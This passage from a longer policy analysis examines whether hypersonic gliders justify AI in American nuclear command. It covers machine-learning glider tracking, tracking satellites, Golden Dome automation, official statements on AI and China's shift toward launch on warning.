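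Later writers mostly cite the 2019 article as a warning. Klare (2020), in *'Skynet' Revisited*, used it as the extreme case in a survey of nuclear automation, and feared a "flash war" in which American, Russian and Chinese systems reacted to one another's preparations until they launched. Andersen, in *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, a 2023 article for *The Atlantic*, rejected the proposal but wrote that its proponents were "right about the decision window", and that hypersonic missiles could halve it again. CSIS had also allowed that the diagnosis might be correct. Both conceded too readily that decision time is shrinking, since an intercontinental glider cuts only about five minutes from a 30-minute flight, and at short range ballistic missiles are nearly as quick.

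The proposal has found few other public advocates. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), by Schwartz and Horowitz, says that "some scholars" have called for an American dead hand and cites only Lowther and McGiffin. In 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz advised NATO countries against automating launch and recommended stronger second-strike forces, the same remedy Horowitz had pointed to in 2019. Lowther and McGiffin have kept making their case, including in *Enhancing Decision-Making*, an episode of Lowther's podcast, NucleCast.

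No government is known to have adopted the proposal. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that at a public debate in January 2025 on whether to use AI in the American nuclear enterprise, even the side in favour did not want AI to decide on a launch. The manual mode, in which software sorts the warning data and a person decides, is much closer to official thinking. Shanahan quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, telling senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" but keep it subordinate to human authority.

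## Machine learning for detecting and tracking gliders

Gliders give engineers a more direct reason to use AI for tracking than for launch decisions. Because a glider can turn, a computer has to keep estimating where the glider is and where it could go next, often from faint or infrequent sightings, and machine learning suits this kind of problem.

### Why a glider's path is hard to predict

Gravity governs a ballistic warhead's flight, so a computer can calculate where it will land once a sensor has measured its position and velocity for a short time. The same measurements of a glider show only its present course.

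If a tracker loses sight of the glider and assumes it has not turned, its error grows like this:

position error = ½ × a × t²

Here a is the sideways acceleration missing from the tracker's prediction, and t is the time since the last sighting. A glider flying at 5 km/s accelerates sideways at about 5 m/s² if it rolls 40 degrees to one side and holds its height. It could be about 2 km from its predicted position after a 30-second gap, and 36 km away after 120 seconds. The area to search grows even faster, from about 16 km² to more than 4,000 km².

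The surest way to reduce this error is to observe the glider more often, which takes more sensors. Better software helps most when observations are sparse or unreliable.

### From a hot spot to a track

The first step is to detect the glider. A satellite's infrared sensor takes repeated images, and the glider's hot skin appears in them as a bright dot. Sunlit clouds and faulty pixels can produce bright dots too. Software removes this clutter by comparing each image with earlier ones and keeping only the dots that stand out by more than a set threshold. A lower threshold catches fainter gliders but lets more clutter through. In an image of a million pixels, a false-alarm rate of one pixel in 100,000 still leaves ten false dots. A neural network trained on labelled images can also use a dot's shape and how it changes, which may help it reject glints that a simple threshold would let through.

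Next, the software has to join sightings of the same object into a track. It predicts where each object should appear next and looks for a dot near that point. This is harder when several objects fly close together, or when a long gap between sightings has widened the search area. A learned model can compare brightness and movement to choose the most likely match. One satellite measures only the direction to the glider, so finding its distance usually requires a second satellite viewing it from a different angle.

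Each measurement contains some error, so the tracker doesn't simply accept the latest one. It usually applies a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

For a single quantity measured directly, K = P ÷ (P + R), where P is the expected squared error of the prediction and R is that of the measurement. If the prediction is typically wrong by 2 km and the measurement by 1 km, K is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8, so the filter moves 80 percent of the way from the prediction to the measurement.

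The prediction depends on a model of how the object moves. If the model assumes straight flight and the glider turns, the filter relies too heavily on its prediction, and its estimate falls behind the glider. Engineers therefore run several models at once and give more weight to those that predict the sightings well. For example, if a straight-flight model and a turning model start with equal weight, and the next sighting is five times as probable under the turning model, the turning model's weight rises from 50 to 83 percent.

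*A Hierarchical Adaptive Moment Matching Multiple Model Tracking Method* (Shao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for radar. It allows a glider to fly steadily, manoeuvre irregularly or oscillate regularly in each of three dimensions, and lists 25 of the 27 possible combinations as models. Running too many models together slows the computer and can make the estimate worse, because the models compete. The tracker therefore drops a model whose probability stays low over several readings and brings in more promising ones. In simulations, it located gliders more accurately than existing methods.

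The method doesn't use a neural network, so it's possible to improve a glider tracker without machine learning. Two members of the team work at a unit of China's People's Liberation Army, which suggests that Chinese forces are also preparing to track gliders. Other researchers combine the two approaches. *Space-based deep learning multi-model tracking of hypersonic targets* (2026) addresses the problem that a tracker with only one motion model can lose a glider that weaves around defended areas.

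Finally, the tracker forecasts the path by running its motion models forward without new sightings to correct them. Researchers have tried to replace the models with neural networks most often at this step.

### Forecasts tested on simulated flights

Liu, Zhou and colleagues at China's Air Force Engineering University trained a network on simulated gliders in *Intent-Aware CNN–Informer for Long-Horizon Trajectory Prediction* (2026). They generated 658 flights that started at about 6 km/s and steered around three no-fly zones, then set aside 65 for testing. The network used 200 seconds of each glider's flight to forecast its path for the next 150 seconds.

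| Method | Average error | Error after 150 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' network | 7.6 km | 20 km |
| Transformer, the type of network behind language models | 9.2 km | 25 km |
| SSD-LSTM, an older type of network | 15 km | 43 km |
| Curve fitting with flight equations | 36 km | 138 km |

The curve-fitting method is a weak baseline. By the simple formula above, it would take an unforeseen acceleration of about 12 m/s² to cause an error of 138 km in 150 seconds. The improvement of about a fifth over the Transformer is a better measure of what the new design adds.

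The network also received the locations of the no-fly zones and the glider's destination, neither of which a real tracker would have. The destination is what warning officers would want to find out. When Liu and colleagues added random errors to the destination's coordinates that were as large as the coordinates themselves, the network's average error rose by less than 0.1 percent. They consider this a sign of robustness. But the test flights headed for the same places past the same no-fly zones as the training flights, so the result could also mean that the network had learned the few possible routes and hardly needed to be told the destination.

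Sensor noise reduced forecast accuracy more. With position errors of up to about 500 metres and speed errors of up to 30 m/s, the average forecast error rose to 12.6 km, though the error after 150 seconds rose only to 22.5 km.

*A Hypersonic Target Trajectory Prediction Method Based on EGNN and Transformer* (2025), by researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University and two other Chinese institutions, reports a much smaller error. Their network's typical position error was 532 metres, 23.8 percent better than the next-best method. However, its typical speed error was 268 m/s, which would put a straight-line forecast 16 km off after one minute. The 532 metres therefore probably applies to forecasts only a short time ahead, and it does not show that this network is better than Liu and colleagues' network.

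Some published results are much weaker. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (Baradaran, 2025) reports "high accuracy" from a single simulated 300-second flight, without comparing the network with any other method. Nothing in the flight equations would make the missile turn sideways. The typical error for forecasts one step ahead is 3,330, presumably in metres. If each step is the simulation's 0.1 seconds, the missile moves only about 510 metres per step, so assuming it had not moved would have been more accurate.

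All three studies appear to rely on simulated flights. *MSCNN-BiLSTM-AM*, a related study, describes the Northwestern Polytechnical data as simulated and adds real position broadcasts from ordinary aircraft, which do not fly like gliders. Governments have better data, at least on their own weapons. Albon (2024) reported in *Missile Defense Agency satellites track first hypersonic launch* that American satellites first followed a hypersonic test flight in June 2024. But Avangard's last known flight test was in 2018, before any of the new tracking satellites reached orbit. A network trained on simulated Avangard flights learns engineers' assumptions about how the glider flies, which may be wrong.

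### More satellites, closer to the ground

The United States is building a network of tracking satellites in low orbit. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit for Congress, reports that the Pentagon's Space Development Agency plans at least 300 to 500 of them and has nearly $11 billion committed to the work. GAO says the programme is partly a response to hypersonic weapons that current satellites do not easily detect, identify or track. This is clear evidence that hypersonic missiles are driving some of the spending on early warning, though the money is going to sensors rather than AI.

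The older warning satellites orbit at about 36,000 km. A satellite at about 1,000 km, directly above a glider, would receive roughly 1,300 times as much of its infrared light through the same lens. But it covers a much smaller part of the Earth, so the network needs hundreds of satellites, and the software must carry each track from one satellite to the next. A missed handover leaves a gap in the track, and errors grow quickly during such gaps.

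The network is behind where the agency hoped it would be, and GAO urges the agency in its report's full title to be "more realistic and transparent" about the risks to delivery. Scully (2026) reported in *SpaceX Rocket Delivers Satellites for Military's New Missile Warning/Tracking System* that a launch in July 2026 ended a pause in deliveries. Dinner (2026) reported in *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion* that the agency also announced agreements that month worth up to $1.75 billion for 36 more satellites.

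Wright and Tracy doubt that satellites should come first. They argue that ground radars can already detect the gliders they studied early enough for interceptors to engage them, so better interceptors matter more. They point to a Missile Defense Agency animation in which ships' radars guide the defence of an aircraft carrier without depending on new satellites. Their argument is convincing for a fleet with radars spread around it, but less so for the Arctic, where a glider could pass between radar stations unseen.

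### False tracks and scattered data

Machine learning could also help operators discard tracks that do not belong to missiles. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force in 2024 that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also describes the related ideas of comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles and looking for unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor.

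These are sensible uses because developers can test them against recordings of real launches and real faults. They would help least with a new type of glider, whose speed, shape and altitude might match nothing in the training data. A program that discards too many odd tracks could then discard the track of a real glider.

The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, wants a broader system. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for proposals due in September 2026, seeks AI that combines live video, satellite images, radar readings and classified intelligence. The system should distinguish closely spaced objects, attach a confidence score to each alert and show where the information came from. It should deliver results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two.

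DIU wants the alerts to support workflows in which an analyst decides, a person supervises, or the process runs automatically. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) connects the project with overworked operators and scarce interceptors in the wars in Ukraine and Iran. DIU's project description mentions neither hypersonic missiles nor nuclear command. An earlier DIU request, from February 2026, does mention hypersonic missiles, but it is for cheap sensors that can track them and tell real missiles from decoys, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon's Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*.

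### Automation in Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the American missile-defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is supposed to combine the tracking satellites with interceptors on the ground and in orbit. It is partly meant to defend against an attempt to kill the country's leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

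Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, says defences "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence" to counter the speed, manoeuvrability and lethality of new threats. This official statement directly links fast, manoeuvring missiles to AI, but it concerns shooting them down, not nuclear command. Space Systems Command wants space-based interceptors that can attack a missile during its boost, in mid-flight or while it glides, with a demonstration by 2028.

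The programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) quote these remarks in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* and ask who would decide that the threat had accelerated. Both work in the defence industry and support the programme. They argue that in a large attack, software would have to assign hundreds of interceptors within seconds, leaving no time for a person to approve each shot. They want the government to write and rehearse the rules before it fields the first interceptor.

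Much of this time pressure has little to do with gliding. An interceptor that attacks during the boost phase has only the few minutes while the rocket is burning, whether the rocket carries a glider or an ordinary warhead. Automating that job would be attractive even if Russia had never built its Avangard glider.

Golden Dome is still at an early stage. Its first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). In August, Novelly (2026) reported in *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* that the program's leader was appealing to Congress for money. Gopalaswamy and Dant add that the contracts awarded so far cover interceptors, satellites and launches, but not the rules for deciding what to shoot.

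### What an interceptor needs and what a president needs

An interceptor has to hit the glider itself, so the tracker must keep correcting its forecast of the glider's path until the interceptor's own sensor can take over. A delay of even a few seconds matters because the glider travels several kilometres per second.

A president deciding whether to retaliate can tolerate a much larger position error. An error of twenty kilometres hardly matters for telling whether a glider is heading for Washington or for missile silos in Montana. But the president needs to know where the flight will end, and the networks have shown useful accuracy only over much shorter periods.

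On a 25-minute flight from Russia, the glide begins about ten minutes after launch. If satellites began tracking the glider immediately, the network built by Liu and colleagues would have its 200 seconds of data shortly after minute 13 and could forecast the path to about minute 16, nine minutes before impact. To launch all the silo missiles before impact, the president would have to decide by minute 15, so this forecast would not identify the target in time. It could rule out some targets, but so could a simple calculation of how far the glider could turn.

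The network produces a forecast in less than five milliseconds, and DIU's five-second limit is a small fraction of the three minutes that Blair allows for assessment.

The satellites could make a bigger difference, because a continuous track would give officers evidence about a glider that had passed undetected between the Arctic radars. The track would not count as confirmation under the two-sensor rule, however. Machine learning would help keep the track continuous, but most of the gain would come from having satellites in the right places.

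Even with more precise tracking, people will still have to judge whether a launch is a genuine threat, which is the hardest part of the assessment. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context this judgment requires. Missile defenders can also accept more false tracks than nuclear warning officers can, in order to miss fewer missiles. The new satellites will support Golden Dome and supplement the existing warning system, so engineers will need to ensure that a threshold chosen for firing interceptors doesn't determine what the president is told about a nuclear attack.

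## AI in American nuclear command: uses and stated reasons

The tracking satellites are part of a larger Pentagon project to replace much of the nuclear command system, whose basic design dates from the 1960s. Since 2025, senior officers have said openly that AI will support nuclear decisions. They have said much less about where they will use it, and they seldom give hypersonic missiles as the reason.

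### Replacing an analogue system

Many parts of the system still use analogue electronics, which engineers are only now converting to digital, according to Hays. Most uses of AI depend on this conversion, because software cannot learn from data held in old, incompatible machines. The conversion also gives hackers more to attack.

Strategic Command sets the requirements, while the armed services and other agencies buy and run the equipment. Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the bombers and silo missiles, is responsible for 68 percent of the command systems. That figure comes from *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee in October 2025, before he took over Strategic Command. He also reported progress on a new airborne command post and new communications satellites.

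Officials certify key equipment to show that it will perform exactly as intended, even during an attack. The certification rules are classified. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that planners have preferred software whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. Large neural networks are a poor match for this preference because nobody can work out in advance how they will respond to every possible input. Hays raises a similar problem with the new tracking satellites. A report from SBIRS, which is certified, might be enough on its own to wake the president, but it is unclear how much weight officers should give to data from an uncertified network.

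### From maintenance to launch authority

A mistake by AI matters more the closer the software is to the launch decision, and maintenance software is the furthest from it. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* reported that the Air Force wanted a single AI interface for about 60 disconnected data systems used to maintain its Minuteman III silo missiles. Those missiles may have to serve until they are 66 or even 80 years old. Mishra and Reiner describe programs that use past equipment failures to predict the next one. A bad prediction might put a missile out of service but could not launch one.

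Public evidence shows that the United States is preparing to use AI in nuclear communications, but not that it already does. The new satellites, expected to replace the current ones by the 2030s, have a modular design so that AI can be added later. Hays expects this software to manage traffic and spot faults automatically. Simpler automation has done related work for decades. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes a network that began carrying emergency orders to American forces in 1968. Once a person had started a message, the network could deliver it even if an attack then destroyed the command centre. It is not publicly known whether machine learning now helps route any launch orders.

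The clearest example of AI already in use is NORAD's Pathfinder program, which supports intelligence analysis and warning. It combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, previously held in separate systems, into one picture. Mishra and Reiner say Pathfinder lets operators assess threats faster, but they do not say how many minutes it saves in a nuclear warning.

There is a stated intention to use AI for decision support, but no publicly identified product. In March 2025, General Cotton testified that AI would speed up human decisions, asked for data scientists and computing platforms, and spoke of "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". Six months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. The two statements are hard to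 reconcile, especially as Shanahan quotes from the same testimony. Shanahan may have meant that nobody had announced a specific programme, which would be consistent with Cotton's general ambition.

Planning is even closer to the decision. Besides its prepared war plans, Strategic Command can write new options to suit a crisis, which is called adaptive nuclear planning. Hays suggests that AI could speed up damage assessment after a strike, which would inform these plans. The plans are classified, and there is no public evidence that AI drafts them. Software that did could influence the president's decision, because a president is unlikely to order a response that is not among the options offered. Horowitz and colleagues warn that automation could narrow leaders' options in this way.

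Nobody in office has publicly proposed giving AI launch authority. Cotton promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. The word "informing" extends this promise to warning and advice, but the promise does not specify how much a person must check before passing on the software's output.

### The reasons officials give

Correll took command in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). At Strategic Command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, Correll listed "integrating artificial intelligence and autonomous systems" among the Pentagon's current tasks, Salem reported in *STRATCOM*. Modernising nuclear command was listed separately, so the remark does not show that the AI will be part of the nuclear command system.

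Correll was discussing a different subject in Breaking Defense's *'No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,' STRATCOM chief says* (2026), which lists AI with the internet, social media and cyber operations as something that spreads the effects of a war far beyond the battlefield. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that Golden Dome's leaders do want AI for speed, but for missile defence.

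| Date | Who | What they said about AI | Reason given for AI or modernisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Congress, in the annual defence act | It should not compromise nuclear safeguards | None |
| March 2025 | Cotton | It will support and speed up human decisions | Faster decisions |
| October 2025 | Correll, written answers | Nothing in the answers on nuclear command | Resilience, cyber threats |
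| August 2026 | Air Force | It could bring maintenance data together | Ageing missiles, scattered data |
| September 2026 | Golden Dome's leaders | It has a key role in command and control | Faster decisions |
| 2026 | Correll, Deterrence Symposium | The Pentagon is integrating it | Emerging technologies, complex threats |

None of these reasons is specifically about hypersonic missiles. Correll's written answers are the best place to check this because they are long and cover both AI and hypersonic weapons. Correll mentions hypersonic weapons in at least four answers. In one, Correll says Russia, China and North Korea are developing them, and in another, that Golden Dome must defend against them. Two others concern hypersonic weapons that Correll wants for the United States. Correll does not name a particular missile in any of the answers, or say how many minutes of decision time the president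 would lose because of one.

The committee also asked Correll eleven questions about nuclear command. In answering them, Correll mentioned neither hypersonic missiles nor AI, but promised to "explore all possible technologies". Correll did mention AI in other answers, about managing the radio spectrum and educating senior officers.

Other motives are easier to find. Correll stressed China's growing arsenal and the danger of facing several nuclear-armed opponents at once as reasons to modernise the forces, not to adopt AI. International competition in AI is mainly a motive for adopting it across the government as a whole. Shanahan notes that federal agencies are trying out generative AI under a Trump administration order meant to secure American leadership in the field.

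Outside government, Hays does connect hypersonic missiles with nuclear command. In his paper, he lists Russia's hypersonic weapons among the problems modernisation must address, and says regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles may leave only minutes of warning. This grouping obscures the fact that an intercontinental glider takes much longer to arrive than a regional or submarine-launched missile.

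A phrase like "complex threats" could well include hypersonic missiles, and classified plans may be more specific. But an official who believed these missiles made AI necessary would have strong reason to say so when asking Congress for money. Space Systems Command has made a similar claim about missile defence.

### One briefing, minute by minute

Suppose software prepared the president's first briefing by gathering the satellite report, any radar data and recent intelligence, then matching them with the planned responses. Related software would help connect the conference and format the order. The time savings below are fairly generous assumptions applied to Blair's timetable.

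| Step | Minutes now | Minutes with software | What limits the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 1 | The satellite has to see the exhaust |
| Assessment | 3 | 1 | Crews must still vouch for the warning |
| Reaching the president | 5 | 4 | Staff have to find people and connect them |
| Briefing | 1 | 1 | People speak and listen at a fixed pace |
| Transmission | 3 | 2 | The president must prove his or her identity |
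| Launch | 7 | 7 | Crews check the order, then fire over five minutes |
| Total | 20 | 16 | |

With a 30-minute flight and Blair's three-minute margin, software would give the president 11 minutes to deliberate instead of 7. With a 25-minute glider flight, the president would have 6 minutes instead of 2. If the software worked this well, it would restore four of the five minutes lost to the glider.

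However, three of the four minutes would be saved in the briefing, which would end at minute 7 instead of minute 10. Radars would still not confirm a ballistic attack until minutes 10 to 15, so the president would mostly gain time to think about a warning based on satellites alone. The minute saved in transmission is more useful because it postpones the deadline, leaving more time to consider the radar report.

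At an ordinary speaking pace, a 60-second briefing contains about 150 words. AI could not shorten it much without leaving something out, but it could help select which 150 words the president heard. It could therefore affect the decision much more by shaping the briefing's content than by saving time.

The wording of a warning also matters. In 1983, the Soviet system showed Petrov the words "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had measured a flash. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a display showing "flash" would reduce automation bias, because the operator would know what the sensor had detected. They acknowledge that the operator would then have to interpret the reading. Doing so would use up some of the time that AI was supposed to save.

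### Buying time and removing checks

Horowitz and colleagues make the general argument that automation can give leaders more time to decide as well as less. If software processes warnings and sends orders faster, leaders can spend longer on ambiguous evidence before they have to act. But a shorter procedure usually has fewer steps, and each step is a chance for somebody to notice an accident or stop misuse.

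Missile targeting shows both effects. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. Automation reportedly let each country restore its wartime targets in ten seconds, and Horowitz and colleagues think this made leaders comfortable with the arrangement. But Russian missiles launched without a flight plan would reportedly switch back to their wartime targets automatically, so an accidental launch could still hit the United States.

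The minutes that automation saves may not go to the president. Commanders could use them for another check or come to expect an earlier decision. Some existing delay is also deliberate. Hays points out that the electronic locks on American warheads slow the final steps to leave room for human oversight, and that software designed for speed could work against this.

The promise to keep a human in the loop only partly addresses these concerns. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. People made the final decision to fire in both cases, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". The comparison is imperfect because nuclear warning has more layers of review than a Patriot battery, but the incidents show that a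 person can approve every shot and still exercise little judgement.

Horowitz and colleagues expected countries to accept more of these risks if they feared losing their ability to retaliate. By that reasoning, the United States should be among the most cautious, because it can retaliate from its submarines. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues thought military bureaucracies were unlikely to lead the way in using machine learning for nuclear operations. Mishra and Reiner see a marked change since then. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review did not mention AI, whereas Cotton wanted more of it in 2025.

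The rapid improvement of AI is a more likely explanation for the change than hypersonic missiles. Russia fielded Avangard during those years, so hypersonic missiles could have contributed, but Cotton does not mention them in his passage on AI.

### Influence from outside the nuclear system

Even if AI were kept out of nuclear command, it would still influence nuclear decisions through other military systems. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, according to Shanahan, and far more ordinary military networks and sensors supply them with information or could do so. Shanahan's examples of AI outside nuclear command include the image-recognition programs of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI effort that began in 2017, and language models that staff use to analyse a mission.

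An error could pass through several of these systems before reaching the president, even if the nuclear command system itself contained no AI and worked perfectly. An image program might misclassify trucks at a Russian base as mobile missile launchers. A language model might then combine several such reports into a summary indicating that Russia was dispersing its nuclear forces. If a satellite alarm came two days later, warning officers would be more likely to believe it.

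Pentagon policy is bringing the conventional and nuclear command systems closer together. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for a network linking all the armed forces' sensors and commanders. The network is supposed to use AI mainly to make sense of incoming information. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command with the network.

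The Soviet Union had an early version of this problem. Its leaders asked the KGB, the intelligence service, to develop VRYAN, a computer program that compared Soviet and American strength. It was supposed to show when they needed to strike first to prevent the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Horowitz and colleagues explain that intelligence officers tended to report what the leaders already believed, so the program's results reinforced the leaders' fears. Those fears peaked during a NATO exercise in November 1983, when Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces. Akhromeyev's calmer account of that period leaves some doubt about how much the program mattered.

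VRYAN affected Soviet thinking over years, so the speed of American missiles had little to do with the errors it reinforced. Missile speed also has little to do with a newer concern, raised in The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (June 2026). The article argues that AI is entering "left of launch" operations, which try to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off, through cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes. It also warns that the kind of intelligence used in recent American strikes on Iran's leaders could make a pre-emptive attack on nuclear forces more tempting. Those strikes were conventional and Iran had no nuclear weapons to fire back, so they are weak evidence of how an American president would treat Russia or China. Still, software that predicts a launch hours ahead gives leaders a reason to strike first as well as more time.

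Intelligence software could also calm a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues note that programs that scan large amounts of data for unusual activity might reassure leaders that an opponent was not preparing to attack. Shanahan accepts that some of AI's effects may differ little from those of older methods, and he does not want to halt its adoption. He proposes that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would be easiest to enforce for the final document, since an analyst would find it much harder to know whether a language model had written the first summary of a report that had since passed through several offices.

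## China: launch on warning and the fear of American AI

Chinese military researchers worry instead that American intelligence software will work. China has about 620 nuclear warheads, most of them in storage, and has long relied on enough missiles surviving an attack to hit back. If AI helped American forces find those missiles, Chinese leaders would have a reason to launch sooner, even if American missiles flew no faster.

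### Striking back later

*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) puts China's arsenal at about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. Chinese leaders had never thought they needed many. In 1958 Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs would be enough to destroy a country like West Germany. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American research institute, says China aims to be able to retaliate devastatingly after a strike meant to disarm it.

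Such a force has to stay hidden, but it has little need for fast decisions. At first China relied on keeping the number of its weapons secret, according to Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*. As American detection improved, this was no longer enough, and China developed mobile missiles on land and in submarines.

China's procedures also rely on having time to prepare. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report that China keeps most of its warheads in regional storage sites and a central site in the Qinling mountains. In a crisis, its forces would go through six stages of alert. At the fourth, designated base commanders may launch once they receive a formal order from the Central Military Commission, the body that runs the armed forces. The fifth is a preparatory order with exact timings, and the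 sixth is the launch order. A force that has to launch within half an hour of a warning would need to complete most of these stages before the warning.

Kristensen and colleagues see little need for such haste. An attack on China would probably follow a period of tension, which would leave time to fit the warheads. No attacker could destroy every launcher hidden in tunnels across the mountains, so some missiles would survive.

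The weak point in this argument is the number of missiles that would survive. Suppose 30 did, each with one warhead, and American defences stopped nine in ten. Three would get through, one fewer than Mao thought necessary for West Germany. Today's defences could not stop nine in ten, but Golden Dome is supposed to be far more capable. Zhang concludes that fear of American strikes and missile defences has driven China's buildup more than anything else.

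### Evidence of a faster posture

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) says China is probably making progress towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which is much the same as launch on warning. In 2024 and early 2025 China launched two more early-warning satellites, probably with infrared sensors. These satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of its launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars, a second kind of sensor, could then confirm the attack.

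China has also built about 320 silos in three desert fields since 2020. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of them with solid-fuel missiles, which crews do not have to fuel before launch. In December 2024 the Chinese military fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as it would have to in a launch on warning.

China's reported alert times are close to the American ones in Blair's timetable, where crews give their assessment by minute 4. Nobody outside China knows how long its leaders would take to send an order or how long its crews would take to carry it out, so the calculation below uses American figures for both. The silo field near Yumen, in western China, is about 9,900 km from the American silos in Montana and 3,800 km from a submarine in the Philippine Sea.

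| Minutes | Missile from Montana | Submarine missile from the Philippine Sea |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 32 | 18 |
| Alert reaches the command centre | −4 | −4 |
| Transmission | −3 | −3 |
| Launch | −7 | −7 |
| Left for the leaders | 18 | 4 |

Four minutes is very little time, and ordinary ballistic missiles launched from a submarine are enough to cause the problem. Software that assessed the satellite data instantly would add at most two and a half minutes, because the satellite would still need up to 90 seconds to detect the launch.

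There is good evidence that China wants the option to launch on warning, but much weaker evidence that it now relies on it. A government white paper of November 2025 mentions improvements in early warning and rapid response, but Liang (2026) points out in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that this does not confirm the Pentagon's claim. Early warning also helps a country that intends to wait before launching, since it gives time to move leaders and disperse launchers. The silos would also be useful without launch on warning, because an attacker who aimed two warheads at each of the 320 would use 640, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 that the United States has deployed.

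A missile in a silo may also have no warhead. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that China had at most 34 warheads deployed with its forces in January 2026, and says its early-warning system is still under development. Corruption may be another obstacle. The Pentagon reports that some silos had malfunctioning lids, and Kristensen and colleagues suggest that the dismissal of senior officers may have made China's leaders less willing to arm missiles in peacetime.

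Launch on warning would be hard to reconcile with China's promise of no first use. China's report to a nuclear treaty conference in April 2026 still says it will strike back if it "suffers a nuclear attack". China would start the nuclear war itself if it launched on a false alarm, or if the incoming missiles were real but conventional, as American hypersonic missiles are meant to be.

### The New York Times review

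In November 2026 Chris Buckley, chief China correspondent of the New York Times, published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the findings. The Chinese researchers fear that AI will help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster, leaving too few to retaliate. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told Buckley that Beijing thinks AI is making its missiles much harder to protect. Jacob Stokes, of a Washington research institute, said that America's lead in advanced chips adds to the worry.

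Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, the Chinese military's leading research institute, wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

That sentence is about how fast the United States could act, but it is easily retold as a claim about how long anyone would have to react. Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* (2026), an Emirati newspaper article, describes the 90 seconds as the time left for decisions in a nuclear crisis. The figure is also unrelated to the 90 seconds in the Pentagon's report, which is how long a Chinese satellite takes to detect a launch.

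### What 90 seconds could mean

The quoted sentence includes no calculation, test or named American system to support the figure. The figure is also hard to reconcile with what outsiders know of American procedure. Fifteen to thirty minutes is roughly the flight time of a missile aimed at the United States, so it limits how long a decision can take, and AI cannot change it. If the 90 seconds began with an enemy launch, detection would take the first minute, leaving 30 seconds for a presidential briefing that lasts a minute. Only a system that bypassed the president could work that fast, and American policy rules out such a system.

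The figure makes more sense for a narrower job, such as spotting a mobile launcher and choosing a weapon to hit it. In a first strike, the United States would decide when to attack, so speed would matter mainly against targets that can move.

Suppose American sensors briefly detect a launcher, then lose track of it as it drives off at 40 km/h. If the decision to fire takes 15 to 30 minutes and a submarine-launched missile then flies for 18 minutes, the launcher could be 22 to 32 km away when the warhead arrives. If the decision takes 90 seconds, the launcher could be 13 km away. The faster decision shrinks the area where the launcher might be from 1,500–3,200 km² to about 530 km². That helps the attacker, but one warhead would still cover only a small part of the area.

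To do better, the United States would have to keep the launcher in view and correct the weapon's aim during the flight. A glider could in principle make such corrections, unlike an ordinary ballistic warhead. American gliders would therefore worry China more if they were paired with good tracking software, and their ability to steer would worry it more than their speed.

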